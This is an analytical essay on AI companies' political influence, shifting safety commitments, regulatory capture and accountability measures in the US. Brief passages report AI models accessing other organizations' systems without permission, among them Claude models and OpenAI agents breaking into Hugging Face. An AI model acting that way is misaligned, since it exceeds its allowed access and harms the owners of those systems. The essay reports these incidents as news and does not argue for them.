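Timing alone can't show whether a company changed its safety commitments for political reasons, because there have been so many political events. Suppose there were ten major ones in 700 days, and any change within 30 days after one of them counted as suspicious. If those periods didn't overlap, they would cover 300 days, so a change made on a random date would have a 43 percent chance of counting as suspicious.

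If closeness to Trump weakened safety promises, the closest companies should have weakened theirs most. Anthropic, which had the worst relations with the administration, dropped one of the strongest promises in the industry. OpenAI, whose president had given millions to Trump's super PAC, tightened its safety rules a year after the gift. This pattern counts against a simple link, but six companies and a handful of changes are too few to rule one out.

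Other explanations fit at least as well:

- **Competition** is in the stated reasons for the first three changes. It also explains why similar exceptions appeared at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose political positions differ so much.
- **Security incidents** best explain OpenAI's pauses and much of the Accord's wording. Mascellino links the clause on hacking to cases disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, including four in which Claude models accessed other organizations' systems without permission.
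- **Commercial pressure** could work in either direction. A company may weaken a rule to release a product sooner, or strengthen one to reassure investors. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding when Altman said it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the same day, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

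There is direct evidence of political influence in three cases, but none shows a company weakening its rules to please a political ally. The clearest case is the Accord. A chief executive and the House Speaker talked at a state dinner, officials reportedly helped with the text, and a government task force later got the companies to accept deadlines. Political contact produced these commitments, although Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised.

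In the second case, the government used pressure. The Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's newest models after working with the company on new safeguards. This links the safeguards to government action much more firmly than a shared date would.

The third is Anthropic's revised policy, where politics did help weaken a promise. The company wrote that government policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, while federal work on safety had made little progress. It had hoped its promises would encourage rivals and governments to adopt similar ones, and it no longer wanted to bear the burden alone. This is evidence about the political climate, not about Anthropic's political ties. The explanation also deserves some caution, because a company may find it easier to blame Washington than to admit that it doesn't want to fall behind.

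No public document or witness account shows that an official asked Google to drop its weapons pledge or asked OpenAI to add its clause about rivals, though such a request might have left no trace. Google's case is harder to judge because it wanted to sell AI to the military and to get along with a new president, and dropping the pledge helped with both.

### Whether closeness helps or hurts safety

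Critics worry that friendly companies give the government an excuse not to regulate. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* presents the Accord as confirmation that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a technology research center at Harvard, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the risks.

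Their concern is stronger because the administration also had political reasons to want an agreement. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* notes that the companies signed five weeks before the midterms, when data centers were a problem for Republicans. Trump said that the executives had also agreed to reduce opposition to data centers by funding local schools or taking steps to cut energy costs. He and the companies could use one lunch to reassure voters about both AI safety and data centers. This gave both sides a reason to prefer something they could announce that afternoon to a detailed law, though it doesn't make the safety promises insincere.

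The case for close ties to the administration starts with who signed the Accord. Trump had banned Anthropic's products from federal agencies in February. Seven months later, Anthropic's head signed the Accord with Trump, who had just rejected guardrails, and then told reporters outside the White House that AI had "very real risks". An outsider campaigning for a law would have had trouble getting Trump to sign a document containing the words "external auditor". The Accord also covers xAI, which hadn't signed the 2023 commitments. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the Accord as a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

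But safety advocates got this hearing mostly through Amodei, who runs one of the companies that the Accord is supposed to restrain. Apart from Trump, the signers were all company leaders. A safety group that took part might have pressed for published audits or a say in choosing the auditors, and the companies had little reason to want either.

Both sides have a point, and much depends on whether companies treat the Accord as a substitute for legislation. Amodei has not treated it as one. Two months after signing, he called for licensed auditors and a government power to block training, which would make the third layer legally binding and go well beyond it. The other signers have endorsed much less, but a company that opposed even a law requiring the four layers would have trouble explaining why it signed the Accord.

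## Regulatory capture and public accountability

Both critics of the AI industry and some of its allies in Washington accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, but over opposite policies. The critics say companies got the Trump administration to leave them alone. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, says Anthropic wants strict rules because they would hurt its rivals. Almost any policy benefits some company, so knowing who gained isn't enough to settle either accusation.

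### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in 1971, when he argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His examples included state limits on truck weights and licensing rules for occupations. He thought researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects.

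*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that scholars find capture too easily. It gives the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who wrote to a railroad president in 1892 advising him not to seek repeal of the law regulating railroads. Olney expected the new federal commission to adopt the railroads' view. Scholars have since cited his letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one lawyer predicted.

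Their own definition requires regulation to move repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. A claim of capture therefore has to do three things:

1. State what the public interest is, clearly enough that someone else could show the statement to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
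3. Show that the industry deliberately pursued the change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better to scrap or replace it. Capture can also loosen rules, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture. In one of their examples, federal banking agencies used preemption to free national banks from state mortgage laws in the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

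The public interest is especially hard to define for AI. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could judge it by the laws Congress has passed. That works fairly well for xAI's gas turbines, because Congress wrote the Clean Air Act to limit pollution. Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier AI safety, so anyone who alleges regulatory capture in that area has to defend their own account of what the public needs.

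### Research on AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers asked what AI regulation should achieve, showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy, and asked which ones companies were using.

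| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that rules would cost the US an "AI arms race" with China |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding university labs or lending them computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained its model |
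| Status | 7 | Officials' wish to be close to famous executives |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A 2023 promise by Andreessen Horowitz to fund like-minded candidates |

Most of the experts interviewed did not think that companies had captured US AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules designed to keep competitors out, which came up in only three interviews. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it would be to agree on the public interest.

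The study is good evidence of what informed people noticed, but it didn't measure how much any channel changed policy. It also predates Trump's second term and the large AI super PACs, so donations would probably rank higher today. Agenda-setting, the most commonly named channel, barely appears in lobbying reports or election filings.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods of influence into 27 types and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers say they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs. Many of the instances, such as those of lobbying, would need much more evidence to pass Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture.

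*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on some scholars' fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. The study used language models to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources.

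Tran and colleagues find little support for regulatory capture through public comments alone. Their study doesn't cover private meetings or test which comments changed a rule. A company that can call a cabinet secretary directly has less need to cite evidence in public comments.

### Whether the industry captured the administration

Some critics imply that the AI industry's lobbying and political spending won it favorable policies, without showing that they did. Amanda Starbuck of Food & Water Watch said it was "clearly no coincidence" that AI lobbying grew as the White House announced policies friendly to the industry. Campaign Legal Center says the industry's early spending on Trump produced clear "returns". Trump's election could explain both the increased lobbying and the friendly policies, since companies have more reason to lobby a government that might agree with them.

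The table applies the tests to individual policies.

| Policy | The public interest | Did policy move toward the industry? | Evidence that companies caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order against state AI laws | Disputed, but the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against blocking such laws | Yes | Months of lobbying for it |
| Faster data center permits | Disputed: quick construction against local control and clean air | Yes | Weak, since Biden and Trump both wanted to build |
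| Justice Department support for xAI's turbines | Clean air, as set out in federal law | Yes, if the turbines needed permits | None public |
| Chip sales to China | National security, though people disagree about what serves it | Yes, for Nvidia | Huang dealt with Trump directly; his effect is unclear |
| Wind and solar power | Disputed | No | – |

The order against state AI laws comes closest to regulatory capture. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it for months and that Sacks helped shape it. The White House had shelved the idea the first few times Sacks raised it. Trump's existing views therefore don't fully explain the order, and persuasion probably mattered.

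Supporters answer that the order served the public. Marc Andreessen wrote that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer", and Sacks wanted a single national framework. If they are right, the lobbying was ordinary persuasion. The order also didn't repeal any state law, and states kept passing new ones, so even if the industry captured this policy, the capture was weak.

Politicians can also threaten businesses with harmful rules to get their support, which the legal scholar Fred McChesney called "rent extraction" in 1987. Meta's settlement with Trump fits this idea at least as well as it fits capture. Companies would give money to politicians under either theory, so the payments alone can't show which one applies. Researchers would need to know whether a company was seeking a favor or trying to avoid harm, and a company facing a president with this much power may be doing both.

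### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

When Sacks made his accusation in October 2025, he also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In August 2026, he argued that a federal AI agency would create "long queues" of models waiting for approval and put the US at a disadvantage to China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

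Anthropic's main reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that it supports exemptions for small companies. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) says the company proposed an early version of the exemption in California's SB 53 for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, 14 times the cutoff. Amodei adds that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

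SB 53 clearly meets one part of the tests, because Anthropic deliberately supported the law. But the cutoff undercuts his claim that startups bore the harm, and he exaggerates Anthropic's role, since states were considering hundreds of other AI bills.

A better version of the charge concerns Anthropic's large rivals. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other labs already followed, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft but not Meta or xAI. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described the possible motive: a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them at their own expense. Still, making a careless lab publish its safety rules could benefit the public, even if it also helps Anthropic.

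The charge of regulatory capture may be stronger against Anthropic's later proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for slowing it down. A slower race could preserve the leader's advantage. But the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei proposed in November would often apply first to whichever lab was ahead, and might give the others time to catch up.

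*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, yet concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. That history gives some support to Anthropic. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), however, argues that officials who don't understand a fast-moving technology will seek advice from the dominant companies. A new AI agency could therefore come to favor large labs even if none of them had planned it.

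Sacks has his own interest in the outcome, because his venture capital firm invests in AI startups that could gain from light regulation. Wei and colleagues warn that companies sometimes allege capture when it serves their interests. Sacks's argument could still be right, but nobody has shown that Anthropic's lobbying moved policy against the public interest, or that the company intended to hurt smaller rivals.

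Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants product liability rather than an approval system to discipline AI companies. Liability lets people sue after a product injures them, so it can work without a new agency. It is much less useful against a catastrophe that costs more than a company could pay.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

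Federal law generally bars officials, including part-time advisers, from working on matters that affect their own finances. When Trump chose Sacks, Fortune (2024) reported that he wouldn't have to sell his investments but would have to recuse himself where they created a conflict. The White House can waive the duty to recuse, and it did so for Sacks.

The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* reports that a March 2025 waiver for David Sacks covered general cryptocurrency policy. Trump had fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics the month before. Sacks's AI investments later drew conflict-of-interest complaints too. He sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but Michigan Public found that he and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

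Kathleen Clark, an ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers". Sacks replied that selling investments had cost him a lot of money and that the ethics office had found no conflict. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that some risk of self-enrichment was worth accepting to get an adviser who understood AI. That is a fair argument for seeking Sacks's advice, but a weaker one for letting him shape policy while keeping some of his investments.

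In September 2025, Democrats in Congress opened an inquiry into whether Sacks had exceeded his 130-day limit (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation*, 2025). He stayed for six more months. The public learned a good deal about his investments through the rules, but there is no public sign that the rules kept him out of any major AI decision.

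The Revolving Door Project predicts that the science and technology council Sacks now co-chairs will give advice that enriches its members. Like Olney's letter, this prediction is not yet evidence of capture.

### What towns and shareholders can see

Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before discussing a data center. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centers had signed such agreements. A company has legitimate reasons to hide its plans from competitors and land speculators. But residents may not learn which company is coming, or how much water and power the site will use, until officials are nearly ready to vote.

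Public records laws can overcome this secrecy, though slowly. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use from The Oregonian. The city gave up a year later and released records showing that Google's data centers, which were already running, used more than a quarter of the city's water.

Anthropic's stock listing in November 2026 gave the public another source of information. Fortune reported that a securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. With commitments this large, Anthropic badly needs data centers to open on time, which gives it a large stake in permits and power.

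Figures in securities filings deserve more trust than those in a press release because securities law makes false statements to investors risky. But the filings exist to protect investors, so they don't have to list every political gift or describe a public danger that wouldn't materially affect the company's finances. OpenAI has delayed its listing, so the public can't make the same comparison for the two largest independent labs.

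### Federal inquiries, state lawsuits and staff protest

The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to hand over information without accusing them of wrongdoing. In January 2025 its staff described how Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic on terms that required the labs to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. That September the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.

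These studies revealed useful information but led to no penalties. The administration has also asked the FTC to be gentler with AI companies. Trump's AI Action Plan called for a review of investigations begun under Biden that might burden AI innovation, and in December 2025 the commission canceled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service accused of helping people produce fake reviews. The FTC's chairman now helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so he shares responsibility for the administration's AI policy while also policing the companies.

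States have been more willing to confront the labs. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure its business only after it accepted conditions, including a safety committee with power to halt a model's release. They had this leverage because a nonprofit controls OpenAI, so they couldn't have used the same method against Google or Meta.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a July break-in by the company's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state claims that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. The case is at an early stage and has not stopped anything yet. If it continues, the state could obtain internal documents about what OpenAI knew that none of the voluntary safety agreements would require the company to publish. The case will also test how well liability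 works as a check on frontier AI.

Employees know things that outsiders don't, and labs need to retain their staff. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Less than seven weeks later, the heads of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace. The letter may have helped, but the Hugging Face attack had become public in the meantime and gave executives another reason to change course.

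Staff can make it hard for a company to keep a policy, but they usually cannot make the company stick to the new policy that replaces it, as Google's reversal on AI weapons showed.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can also use the courts. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized the plan. In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home. It demanded his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was supporting. NBC News found that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas.

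Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. He said such requests were normal in a lawsuit. Encode denied that Musk had funded it.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for questions about Musk's money, but much less convincing for requests for messages about a state bill or for subpoenas to groups that had taken no part in the case. Responding to a subpoena can take a small nonprofit weeks and run up legal fees, even if a judge later narrows it. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the company's use of subpoenas "doesn't seem great".

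### Reforms and free speech

Campaign Legal Center recommends more disclosure of political donors and stricter rules to keep outside groups independent of candidates. Its larger aim is to end unlimited election spending by corporations and billionaires. Each proposal raises a different free-speech problem.

Donor disclosure has the firmest legal basis. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules in *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that let corporations spend without limit on elections. But in 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, because the rule could deter people from supporting a cause.

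That fear is understandable after the government's treatment of Anthropic. Someone who gives to a group that criticizes the president could reasonably worry about a federal contract. OpenAI's demands also show that a powerful company may want its critics' donor lists. A high disclosure threshold would help. If groups that run election ads had to name only donors of $10,000 or more, the public could see most of the money behind Build American AI, while ordinary supporters stayed anonymous.

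**Stricter coordination rules** fit the Court's reasoning, since the Court allowed unlimited spending on the assumption that outside groups act independently. Opponents say vague rules could punish candidates and advocates for talking to each other. Stricter rules would probably do little about AI money in particular, because the main complaint about Leading the Future is its closeness to OpenAI, and coordination rules cover closeness to candidates.

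Congress could require fuller lobbying reports, in which companies state their position on each bill and attach any legislative text they give to Congress. Under such a rule, the public would have seen Anthropic's draft safety bill without a leak. The Constitution protects the right to petition the government, and companies would object that publishing early drafts discourages frank discussion. Congress could meet part of that objection by delaying publication for a few weeks and exempting small organizations.

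Limits on election spending would need a new Supreme Court decision or a constitutional amendment. Such limits could reduce the influence of donors like the Brockmans, but they could also restrict groups that want stricter safety rules, such as Public First, depending on how Congress wrote them.

None of these reforms would do much about agenda-setting, the channel mentioned most by the experts in Wei and colleagues' study. The study's recommendations include building technical expertise in government and finding independent funding for AI research. Officials who can test a company's claims have less need to rely on the company's word. These measures wouldn't restrict anyone's speech, but Congress would have to pay for them, and the government would have to compete with the labs for the same people.
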